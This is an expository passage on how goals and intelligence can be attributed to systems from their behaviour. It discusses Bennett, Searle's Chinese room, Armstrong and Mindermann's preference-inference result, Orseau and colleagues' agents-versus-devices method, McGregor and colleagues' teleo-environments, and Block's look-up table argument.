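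To keep things simple, Bennett considers an animal whose desires don't change and never conflict. But the dog in the cave may have changed its mind when it felt the cold, or may have had a more limited goal all along. If both explanations unify its behaviour equally well, the unity condition doesn't settle which is right. Bennett accepts this, and agrees with Dennett that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, neither answer is the hidden truth.

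### What happens when the mechanism comes to light

Bennett describes a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. It seems to want the fly and to think that this is the way to get it. Then somebody discovers that the whole pattern is controlled by a fairly simple mechanism, in which the fly's position determines how the tongue moves. Bennett says thoughtful people will respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" People similarly stop crediting ants with intelligence when they learn about pheromones, but Bennett gives a reason for the change of mind.

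The philosopher Donald Davidson took this to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs and goals because of a laboratory discovery. Bennett replies that what counts is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it. If the discovery is correct, the chameleon never had the goal. On Sutton's definition, by contrast, the discovery could change whether the chameleon has the goal, because it changes which description is more useful.

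Another critic doubted that we could ever be confident about an animal, given how little we know about nervous systems. Bennett answers that the variety of the behaviour is itself good evidence, because it would be surprising if one simple mechanism made an animal run, dig, climb and keep quiet, each at the right moment.

Whether the unity condition is behavioural depends on what "a single mechanism" means. If it means one device inside the animal, nobody could be sure of the verdict without looking inside. That reading would also give odd results. Imagine a heating system that predicts the effect of every action open to it and chooses the one that will bring the room closest to 20 degrees. It closes blinds on sunny days, runs the boiler on cold ones and sends a message asking somebody to shut the window. A single procedure inside the system chooses all these actions by comparing every option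 with the goal, so it would be strange if discovering that procedure showed that the system had no goal.

Bennett defines a mechanistic generalisation in terms of kinds of input and output, which suggests a better reading. No single sensory kind or motor kind covers this system's behaviour, so the system meets the condition whatever procedure it runs. Bennett has no objection to this, since he says the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. On this reading, the verdict depends only on the system's policy and on which inputs it can tell apart. This also gives a simpler treatment of the two sealed boxes, one holding a magnet and the other a motor that copies it. Each needle follows one simple rule, so neither has a goal, and nobody needs to open the boxes. The drawback is that a giant table of ready-made responses, such as the one Block imagined in another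 thought experiment, would also meet the condition if its behaviour were varied enough.

It is not clear what counts as *one* generalisation. A list of rules such as "dig at this smell, run at that sight, freeze at this sound" could cover everything the hunting animal does, and somebody could write the whole list as a single sentence. Bennett would surely say that the sentence joins many generalisations together. But a list of two rules is not very different from one rule with an adjustable quantity, and Bennett accepts that the line is fuzzy. He welcomes talk of goals when it unites thousands of mechanisms, rejects it when there is only one, and calls the cases in between "so-so". Later formal versions of the intentional stance offer a way to make this exact, by measuring whether the goal or the list of rules gives the shorter description. But the lengths would depend on the language used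 for the descriptions, as the weights in Υ do.

Even with a fuzzy line, this is a serious answer to the redundancy objection. A zoologist with a complete list of what an animal would do in every situation could already predict everything it does, so the goal would add no predictions. But the list leaves out the fact that a thousand of its entries share a tendency to get the animal food, which the other entries lack. That is a fact about the animal, and it would remain one if nobody were interested in it. The objection still holds in a narrower form, which is that the goal adds nothing to a measure of how well the animal does, such as Υ, because the performance is the same whether or not anybody groups the entries.

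### Searle and the thermostat's "as-if" goals

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle replied that McCarthy's thermostat was a counterexample to this approach. He argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false.

In later work, Searle separated three things that people express in similar words. A thirsty person wants water whatever anyone else thinks, and Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence about thirst has derived intentionality, because it is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty means only that it behaves in some ways *as if* it wanted water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and the lawn has no actual intentionality at all. For Searle, the same is true of the thermostat. Saying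 that it wants the room at 20 degrees may be useful to the householder, but that doesn't make the goal the thermostat's own. He warned that if as-if goals were real goals, everything would have a mind, including a stream that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill.

The stream is not a counterexample to Bennett's account, because one physical generalisation covers its course and so it fails the unity condition. Bennett also does not make goals depend on an observer's convenience, so the charge about usefulness applies more to Sutton and to Dennett's early statements. But Searle would argue that the elaborate heating system with its blinds and messages, like the stream, only behaves as if it wants something, however varied its behaviour is.

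Searle's argument for this is the Chinese room. He imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions about a story, written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it tells him to. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands neither the story nor the questions. As far as he knows, the symbols might not be about anything. Searle argues that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding or for intentionality. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand a word.

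Legg and Hutter don't need to show that the room understands, because they hold that understanding matters only if it affects performance. If a lack of understanding eventually made the room give worse answers, for instance when somebody asked about an event that the story didn't mention, those failures would lower its Υ score. If the answers never got worse, a room without understanding would perform as well as one with it, and Legg and Hutter would call them equally intelligent. This is hard to fault as an answer to a question about measurement, but Searle asked whether the room understands, and his argument already allows for perfect performance.

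Anyone who sides with Legg and Hutter must therefore accept that their measure can't distinguish a system that means what it says from one that only shuffles symbols. Those who also hold that behaviour settles which systems have goals must accept that, under Bennett's condition, a sufficiently versatile heating system would want a warm room in the same sense as a dog wants its dinner, if not to the same degree. They must also accept that, under Dennett's account, there may be no fact about what Ella believed, or even about whether she wanted to live.

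Searle has to accept that two systems could respond identically in every possible situation while only one of them had any goals. Intrinsic intentionality would then add nothing to a prediction of what either would do, as the redundancy objection claims, and Searle would have to say that prediction isn't the purpose of attributing it. He grants that behaviour is some evidence, since we would attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a person until we learned that it was only running a program. With dogs, he also relies on the similarity between their sense organs and ours. He allows that Martians with brains made of different material might have intentionality too, and calls this an empirical question. On his view, watching the Martians wouldn't be enough to answer it, because we would also have to find out which feature of the brain produces intentionality and whether Martians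 have that feature.

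## A stone, a triangle in a grid, and the problem that some goal fits any behaviour

A stone lying in a field might have the goal of lying still, and if so, it achieves that goal at every moment. Searle's stream moves towards something, but an object that does nothing also behaves as if it had a goal.

Under Bennett's unity condition, the stone has no goal, because one simple rule covers everything it does. But the line between one rule and many is fuzzy, and several researchers have tried to replace the condition with a calculation. This is difficult because every policy is the best possible one for some goal.

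### Goals that fit any policy

Suppose an observer decides that the stone receives a reward of zero whatever happens. Lying still is then optimal, but so is any other behaviour, since they all earn the same reward. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) traces this result to papers by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a system's reward from its behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that treating something as an agent with a constant reward never leads to a false prediction or an informative one.

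Another reward gives 1 for each second the stone lies still and 0 if it moves. Lying still is now the only optimal policy, so the goal predicts exactly what the stone will do. An observer can construct a reward like this for any system by listing what the system does in every situation and assigning 1 to each action on the list. A clock would then have the goal of ticking, and a drunk would have the goal of staggering exactly as he does. These goals predict everything only because the observer already knew the behaviour and copied it into them.

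If an observer can choose any goal for a system, every system achieves its goals perfectly, and defining intelligence as achieving goals makes a stone as intelligent as any person. Legg and Hutter avoid this by fixing the rewards in advance. Anyone who wants to find out a system's own goal needs another way to exclude trivial goals.

### Wanting cake, hating cake and not caring

People sometimes fail to do what would get them what they want, which makes their goals even harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat what a person wants and how they pursue it as separate unknowns. A reward function, R, represents the wants and scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer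 who knows the policy, π, has to find a planner and a reward that produce it, so that p(R) = π.

Suppose a man passes a bakery every evening and always buys a cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for walking on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Buys |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Buys |
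| Indifferent: buys whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Buys |

Someone who buys cake may like it and act sensibly, hate it and always do what he least wants, or have no preference and buy it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy has explanations of all three types. They also prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the policy in question is compatible with every reward function.

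Watching the man for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. They distinguish this problem from two milder ones. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes neither the best action nor the person's preferences, so it does no harm. And if an observer knows that someone acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments will rule out the wrong rewards. The cake buyer's case is worse because the observer doesn't know how rational the buyer is.

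The three explanations call for treating the man differently. A friend who thinks he likes cake might bring him one, while a friend who thinks he hates it might walk him home by another street. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such help could go. For any policy the friend adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function fits the man's behaviour, so the friend can't rule that one out by observing him.

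The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so the obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy also generate it, since a short program can apply one to the other. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
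2. Short programs can also build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy. For example, one program pays 1 for whatever the policy does and adds the instruction to pick the highest reward. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy.
3. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanations possible.

A more reasonable account might be that the man enjoys cake, would rather be healthy, and has little willpower after work. This account separates what he wants from where he goes wrong, which is information his policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore more complex than the three simple pairs. Even if it weren't, an observer could reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse them back, which would add a few bits and leave the man's behaviour the same. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether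 the man wants to be healthy or dreads it.

This argument depends on the choice of programming language, as the weights in Υ do. Someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable account is the single character "0" and the program for every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann claim their result only for reasonable languages, which they acknowledge nobody has managed to define.

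Natural selection would soon eliminate a creature that always did what was worst for its survival and offspring, but those may not be its goals. In reply to a similar proposal, Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions.

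The result strengthens the presupposition objection, whose fourth premise is that a record of what a system receives and does contains no aiming. Even a complete record fits every goal, so anyone who finds one particular goal in it has assumed something about how the system pursues its goals, and that assumption isn't in the record. This answers the natural reply to the premise, which was that the goal might be a pattern in the record.

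The table also covers whether the man has a goal at all. The indifferent planner is just his policy, paired with a reward that makes no difference to what he does. Calling him indifferent in this sense means calling him a mechanism. So if preferring simple explanations doesn't favour the explanation that he likes cake over the one that he is indifferent, it doesn't separate agents from mechanisms either.

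### A contest between two kinds of description

Some trivial goal always fits because an observer can make it up after seeing the behaviour. If the observer had to list the possible goals beforehand, they could test whether any of them predicts what the system does next better than a list of mechanical rules does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*, which formalises the contrast between Dennett's intentional and physical stances.

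"Agents and Devices" describes a system either as a device, by how it maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by what it tries to maximise. Any system can be described either way, so the question is which description is better. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the whole path. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule and the goal are about equally simple. For one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter. It is natural to describe this network by a goal even though it only reacts to the position on the board and doesn't search through possible moves.

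Orseau and colleagues compare the two kinds of description by putting many possible devices into one mixture, M_d, and many possible agents into another, M_g. Each candidate assigns a probability to every action the system might take next. The product of the probabilities it assigned to the actions the system took measures how well it predicted the whole sequence. The mixture's probability for the sequence is the average of these products, weighted by how likely each candidate seemed beforehand.

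The observer starts by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the two mixtures gave to the observed behaviour.

### The triangle

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four fixed balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter decides how the triangle moves, and the method has to infer from those moves whether the triangle is pursuing a goal.

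The devices react to the triangle's last move and to what is in the cell ahead of it, which can be a wall, one of the four balloons or nothing. With six possible contents and four possible last moves, there are 24 contexts, and a device is a table that gives a move for each. There are over a hundred trillion such tables, and the method also allows for devices that make mistakes. The first time a context comes up, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time that context comes up, the mixture's probability for that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

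The method considers only four agents, one for each balloon. Each agent wants to reach its balloon and usually makes one of the best moves for getting there. The chance of a worse move is unknown, and the method treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand.

The probability of a long sequence is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed. A lower number means better predictions.

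| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
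| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the two scores differ by 6.85. Its moves are therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. Because the observer started with equal probabilities for agent and device, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or about 99.9%.

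The detour to the blue balloon shows that the method can recognise a goal that a system pursues badly. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a system without that goal would be unlikely to get there. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the moves in wall-following without assuming a wish to avoid walls.

For the random triangle, giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Both descriptions are therefore poor, but the formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two answers. A high probability means only that one description is better than the other.

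The triangle that changes its target resembles the dog in the cave, whose goal nobody could define without assuming that it stayed the same. Orseau and colleagues instead let the agent's goal change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. An observer doesn't have to know in advance whether the goal has changed, because each change lowers the probability of the whole account. An account in which the goal changed every few steps would predict badly, and the method would classify the triangle as a device. But if the method doesn't allow the goal to change, the agent's score is 92.14, worse than the device's 64.49, and the method attributes the same moves to a device.

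### What the verdict depends on

The method can exclude trivial goals only by leaving them off the list. Suppose that, after watching the triangle run in circles, somebody adds a fifth goal that gives a reward of 1 for each correct step round that circle. Orseau and colleagues' general definition permits this, because it allows rewards to depend on the whole history. Their formula assigns a probability of 1/26 to a sequence in which the agent makes the only best move at each of 25 steps. With a weight of 1/5 for the new goal, the agent mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least 1/130, which is a score of at most 4.87. The device mixture's score is still 18.01, so the method now classifies the circling triangle as an agent, with odds of about half a million to one.

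It seems unfair to add only the goal that fits. An honest observer would add every goal of the same kind, such as going round other circles or in figures of eight, and divide the weight among them all. If the list had more than about 2.5 million equally weighted goals and only one fitted, the device description would win again. The result therefore depends on how many goals the observer was ready to consider before the triangle moved.

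The advantage of the agent description also depends on what the devices can sense. The triangle's devices can sense only the next cell, so they can't steer towards a distant balloon. A device that could detect the direction of the magenta balloon, as the torpedo detects the ship's propellers, could follow the rule "move towards the balloon". On an open grid, this rule would predict a straight run about as well as the goal does, so the agent description would lose most of its advantage.

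The result also depends on the equal starting probabilities. If an observer initially thought that only one moving triangle in ten thousand was an agent, the straight run to the balloon would raise the probability that this triangle is an agent to only about 9%. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call their definition relative in the subtitle and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further and argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, which includes the principle used to decide which goals are worth considering.

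### When the mechanism contains the goal

Orseau and colleagues consider a mixture of all the devices that a computer program can describe, which avoids choosing a list by hand. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This is a Solomonoff prior, and it uses the same rule as the weights in Υ.

Counting every program as a device removes most of the contrast between agents and devices. One of these programs is an interpreter that takes a description of a goal, then works out and carries out the best action at each step. The interpreter maps inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. If it is *c* bits long, then any description of an agent has an equivalent description as a device that is at most about *c* bits longer. The device mixture therefore gives any behaviour at least 2^(−*c*) times the probability that the agent mixture gives it, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed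 *c* bits, however long an observer watches.

The replacement also works in the other direction. A short program can turn any device into an agent whose goal is to do what that device would do. If the observer allows such goals, the two mixtures stay within a roughly constant factor of each other, and which one is larger depends on the lengths of two translation programs. These lengths vary with the reference machine, as the weights in Υ do.

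This result supports the redundancy objection's claim that calling a system an agent adds nothing to a full mechanical account, since an observer with unlimited computing power loses at most a fixed number of bits by never using the word. But it does not remove the goal from the description, because the mechanical account that does this well is a program containing a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. For a perfect Go player, the best such program would probably contain the rules of Go, a statement of what counts as winning and a method of finding moves that lead to a win, rather than a list of moves. An observer could call this program a device but would still have to mention winning to explain how it works.

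The agent and device descriptions differ more for observers with limited time. Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior with a speed prior, which also penalises programs for running slowly. The interpreter has to plan, which takes a long time, so it no longer gives every agent a device description with a low penalty. But their method doesn't penalise the time needed to work out the agent's best actions, so almost everything could now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They don't derive this weight, and a stronger or weaker penalty would move the line between agents and devices.

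McCarthy conceded that his reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program all came from the limits of what people can find out. The calculation with the two priors leads to a similar conclusion about agents, that the agent description has a clear advantage only for observers who lack the resources to run the mechanism.

### Beliefs that make sense over time

Another approach is to stop comparing predictions and ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know how a system's internal state changes. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision maker receives clues about a hidden situation, chooses actions and earns rewards that depend on both. To interpret a system as solving such a problem, one assigns to each internal state a belief about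 the hidden situation, in the form of probabilities. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

- When the system receives an input, its new internal state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
- Its output must always be the best action, given the belief.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a machine whose internal state is a number from 0 to 1. If the number is below 0.1188 it outputs action 1, and otherwise action 2. Suppose the number is 0. The machine outputs action 1, and if its next input is 1, the number changes to 1/4. As a piece of arithmetic this looks arbitrary. Now read the number as the machine's belief that a hidden object is in condition A and not in condition B. At 0, it is sure of B. In the problem that Biehl and Virgo use, taken from a paper by Sondik, an object in B that undergoes action 1 is equally likely to end up in either condition. Input 1 then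 has a probability of 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4.

The number in the machine matches for every state and input. Sondik had already proved that the actions are optimal.

The object and its conditions need not exist, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. A machine can therefore be validly interpreted as reasoning about a world it isn't in. It never receives the rewards either, since they are part of the interpretation. This approach can handle the pin that isn't there and the philosopher's stone, which the definitions based on persistence and plasticity could not. But Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with one such interpretation, so the same system under another interpretation is a different agent. Their approach also depends on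 the system's internal state, so it isn't a behavioural definition.

### Every predictable system has a goal of its own

Two later papers by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) again consider only behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a theorist knows a system's whole policy and asks which combinations of beliefs and goals are consistent with it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* contains the proofs. Simon McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, as Simon McGregor McGill, and the new results count against that paper's method.

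The theorist imagines a world that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system can't detect. The system's goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If no policy would do better in that world than the system's own, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it lives there and wanting success. McGregor and colleagues call such a world a teleo-environment, and it represents both the beliefs and the goal.

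Every system has at least one description of this kind. In a world where success is impossible, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom", all policies do equally badly, so every policy is optimal, just as when the reward is always zero.

A stricter test would require the system's policy to be the *only* optimal one, so that the beliefs and goal together determine everything it does. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) passes. For any such policy, they construct a testing environment in which the system has a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single deviation, it enters doom.

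In its testing environment, the stone has a 3/4 chance of success each second, but if it ever moves, it loses all chance of success from the next second on. The table compares lying still with some other things the stone might do.

| Policy | Chance of never succeeding | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie still forever | 0 | 1 |
| Move in the first second | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Lie still, then move in the third second | (1/4)³ = 1/64 | 63/64 |
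| Lie still, then move in the tenth second | (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million | Just under 1 |

Any deviation, however late, leaves some chance of failure, so lying still is the only optimal policy. We can therefore describe the stone as wanting to succeed and believing that any movement would ruin its chances. For a system with inputs, such as a thermostat, the testing environment sends every possible input at random and so checks every response. Suppose a thermostat controlled the heating correctly except after one particular series of readings. There would be a small chance that it received that series before its first success, in which case it would fail.

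A system that acts partly at random never passes this test if all policies are available for comparison. Its chance of success is an average over the policies it mixes, so at least one of those policies does at least as well. By this test, the stone and the clock have goals that fully determine what they do, but a fox that sometimes chooses its path by chance does not. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", although they don't find it mathematically surprising. Behaviour that is optimal for some task is distinguished only by involving no chance, and nobody thinks that is what makes something an agent.

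The restriction to deterministic policies can disappear if the system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about a driver with no memory who passes a series of identical motorway exits and needs to take the second. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never does misses them all. The best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Any other probability of turning off does worse, so this random policy is the only optimal one for a driver without memory. Whether a system has a goal that determines its behaviour therefore depends on what else it could have done, which a record of its behaviour doesn't include.

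Requiring beliefs to stay consistent over time doesn't eliminate the trivial goals either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some imagined world, then after any sequence of inputs and actions the rest of the policy is optimal for a suitably updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the odd addition that the system acts as if it hasn't yet succeeded. If its first attempt probably worked but it can't tell, it should still choose the action that would help if the attempt had failed, because if the attempt worked, the choice doesn't matter. These updates always work when nothing restricts the available policies, so the stone's supposed beliefs update properly too. They can fail for systems with limited abilities, as they do for the forgetful driver.

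McGregor and colleagues say these results call into question whether Orseau and colleagues' method can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since it assumes that someone has already defined the two classes. The theorem doesn't refute the calculation, which doesn't test whether *some* goal fits. Given its four balloons and 24 contexts, the method gives a definite answer about the triangle. But a testing environment for the circling triangle amounts to the fifth goal that reversed the verdict, and by the theorem such a goal exists for every deterministic policy. Whoever draws up the list of goals has to justify leaving such goals out or giving them very little weight.

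The best available justification is that a goal should save effort. "Reach the magenta balloon" is short, and it also specifies what to do from every other cell of the grid and after somebody moves the walls. A goal copied from the behaviour is at least as long as a description of the behaviour, so it saves nothing. The stone's goal saves nothing either, because "it wants to lie still" is no shorter than "it lies still". But under a Solomonoff prior even the balloon goal saves at most a constant number of bits, so this justification works only for observers with limited computing power. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't determine which attributions are more natural or useful than others. They doubt that anyone would gain much from explaining a real agent by its testing environment, and similarly suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what agents can compute.

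Even a goal that passed such a test would lack a feature that philosophers associate with intentionality. McGregor and colleagues note that someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment can't represent this difference, because both beliefs describe the same jar. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a detective who wants to find the murderer from one who wants to find her brother, if the murderer is her brother in every world the theorist considers. McGregor and colleagues think that the way a person represents a goal would show up in delays and errors, and that modelling these would require a lot more mathematics.

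## The look-up table that behaves intelligently

A policy gives a response to every possible history, so somebody could in principle write one out as a list and build a machine that only looks up its next response. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces this idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and McCarthy. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) turned it into an argument against every behavioural definition of intelligence. If Block is right, two systems can respond identically in every situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other isn't intelligent at all.

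### The definition Block attacks

Block begins with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. By "intelligent", Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He improves the definition of intelligence based on this test several times before attacking it, so that his argument doesn't depend on a careless version.

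If intelligence were defined as passing the Turing test, the test could never be wrong, even about a machine that passed by luck. Block therefore changes the definition from passing the test to being disposed to pass it.

Relying on a judge also causes problems. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it replies with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, reports that five of ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a person at a contest in Boston in 1991. An expert might make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style revealed that it was a machine. Block drops the judge and requires only that the replies be sensible. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" in purely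 behavioural terms, but he allows the behaviourist to use the word.

Finally, he replaces the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person isn't disposed to reply sensibly, and neither is a machine that believes it is better off seeming stupid, but both could if those obstacles went away. In the finished definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

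This definition escapes Chisholm's objection to behavioural accounts of desire, because a system whose unusual beliefs or desires stop it from replying sensibly may still have the capacity to do so. Block designed his machine to challenge the definition in a different way, by faking intelligence perfectly without having it. It is hard to see how anything could do this, because such a fake would seem to require intelligence, whereas a good enough actor can fake pain without feeling it.

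### A tree of conversations

A judge can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a finite number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers list everything the judge could type first, including gibberish, and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, and they continue until every conversation fills the hour.

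Imitating a particular person helps the programmers write the table's replies. Block suggests his aunt, whom he called Bertha in 1981 and Bubbles in 1995. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she might say that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

At each turn of the test, the machine finds the judge's remark in the list, prints the reply stored under it, and moves to the part of the tree below that reply.

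As an illustration of the table's size, suppose the judge can choose from 10^15 remarks at each of 20 turns. Block uses 10^15 for the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences and calls the figure utterly arbitrary. The machine has one reply to each remark, so only the judge's turns multiply the number of branches.

| Judge's turns | Branches in the tree |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^30 |
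| 6 | 10^90 |
| 20 | 10^300 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so by the sixth turn there are more branches than atoms. Doubling the conversation's length squares the number of branches.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although its replies are as sensible as his aunt's. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims that looking up stored replies isn't an intelligent way to produce them, not that an intelligent system must think as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

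The argument extends beyond typed conversation, for example to a robot whose eyes send it pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them the robot could receive in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle store an action for each sequence. A table can therefore copy any deterministic policy for a limited time, provided the number of possible inputs is finite.

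### Whether the authors have the intelligence

A defender of the behavioural definition could say that the table isn't a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence, because the programmers' intelligence went into every reply. Block agrees that the programmers deserve the credit. If the machine makes a pun, one of them thought of it. But the definition attributes the capacity to the machine, and we can't tell from its replies whose intelligence they display.

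Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. He seems brilliant to anyone who doesn't know what he is doing. A two-way radio also relays another person's cleverness, but that person has to hear the question first. The people who wrote the table finished before the judge typed anything, so the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to answer without anyone hearing the question.

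Block credits the intelligence of the look-up table's replies to the people who wrote them, but he denies that this reasoning rules out intelligence in every programmed machine. If engineers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, he argues, the solutions it finds are its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

Block adds in a note that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. Authorship therefore explains why the machine's replies mislead us, but the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary. Block admits that he can't say much about the richer kind of processing that intelligence requires. His case depends on the judgement that looking something up isn't thinking. Most people share that judgement about ordinary lists, though nobody has experience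 of a list with 10^300 entries.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block accepts that the machine may be physically impossible, but he thinks its logical possibility is enough to refute a behavioural definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with this capacity is as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physics.

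Shieber grants this but asks whether passing the Turing test could still be overwhelming evidence of intelligence, even if it isn't a logical guarantee. If a machine can respond properly to no more than half of all possible tests, he calculates that its chance of succeeding in more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen tests is below e^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Real judges don't choose at random from every possible conversation, and Shieber offers the mathematics only as an analogy, but it shows how a sample of behaviour can support a claim about a general capacity.

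The table has this general capacity, so Shieber also needs a way to rule out memorisation. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) uses the radius of a memorising machine's storage and the density of the information in it to calculate the longest test the machine could support. Adding storage extends the test very little. For example, a store with room for 10^120 replies would be full after eight turns. A ninth turn would need 10^15 times as much room, so a spherical store would have to be 100,000 times as wide. A judge who gets sensible replies for 20 turns can therefore be confident that the machine isn't just looking them up.

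Block suggests ways to shrink the table. The judge could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine needn't be perfect, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A smaller table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. But the more the machine relies on those tricks, the less obvious it is that it has no intelligence.

A judge could also keep talking until the table ran out of stored replies. Block replies that people can't talk forever either, because they die. A person with unlimited memory and unfailing motivation could perhaps go on forever, unlike the table. But this comparison requires separating a person's thinking from their memory and motivation, which a behavioural definition can't do.

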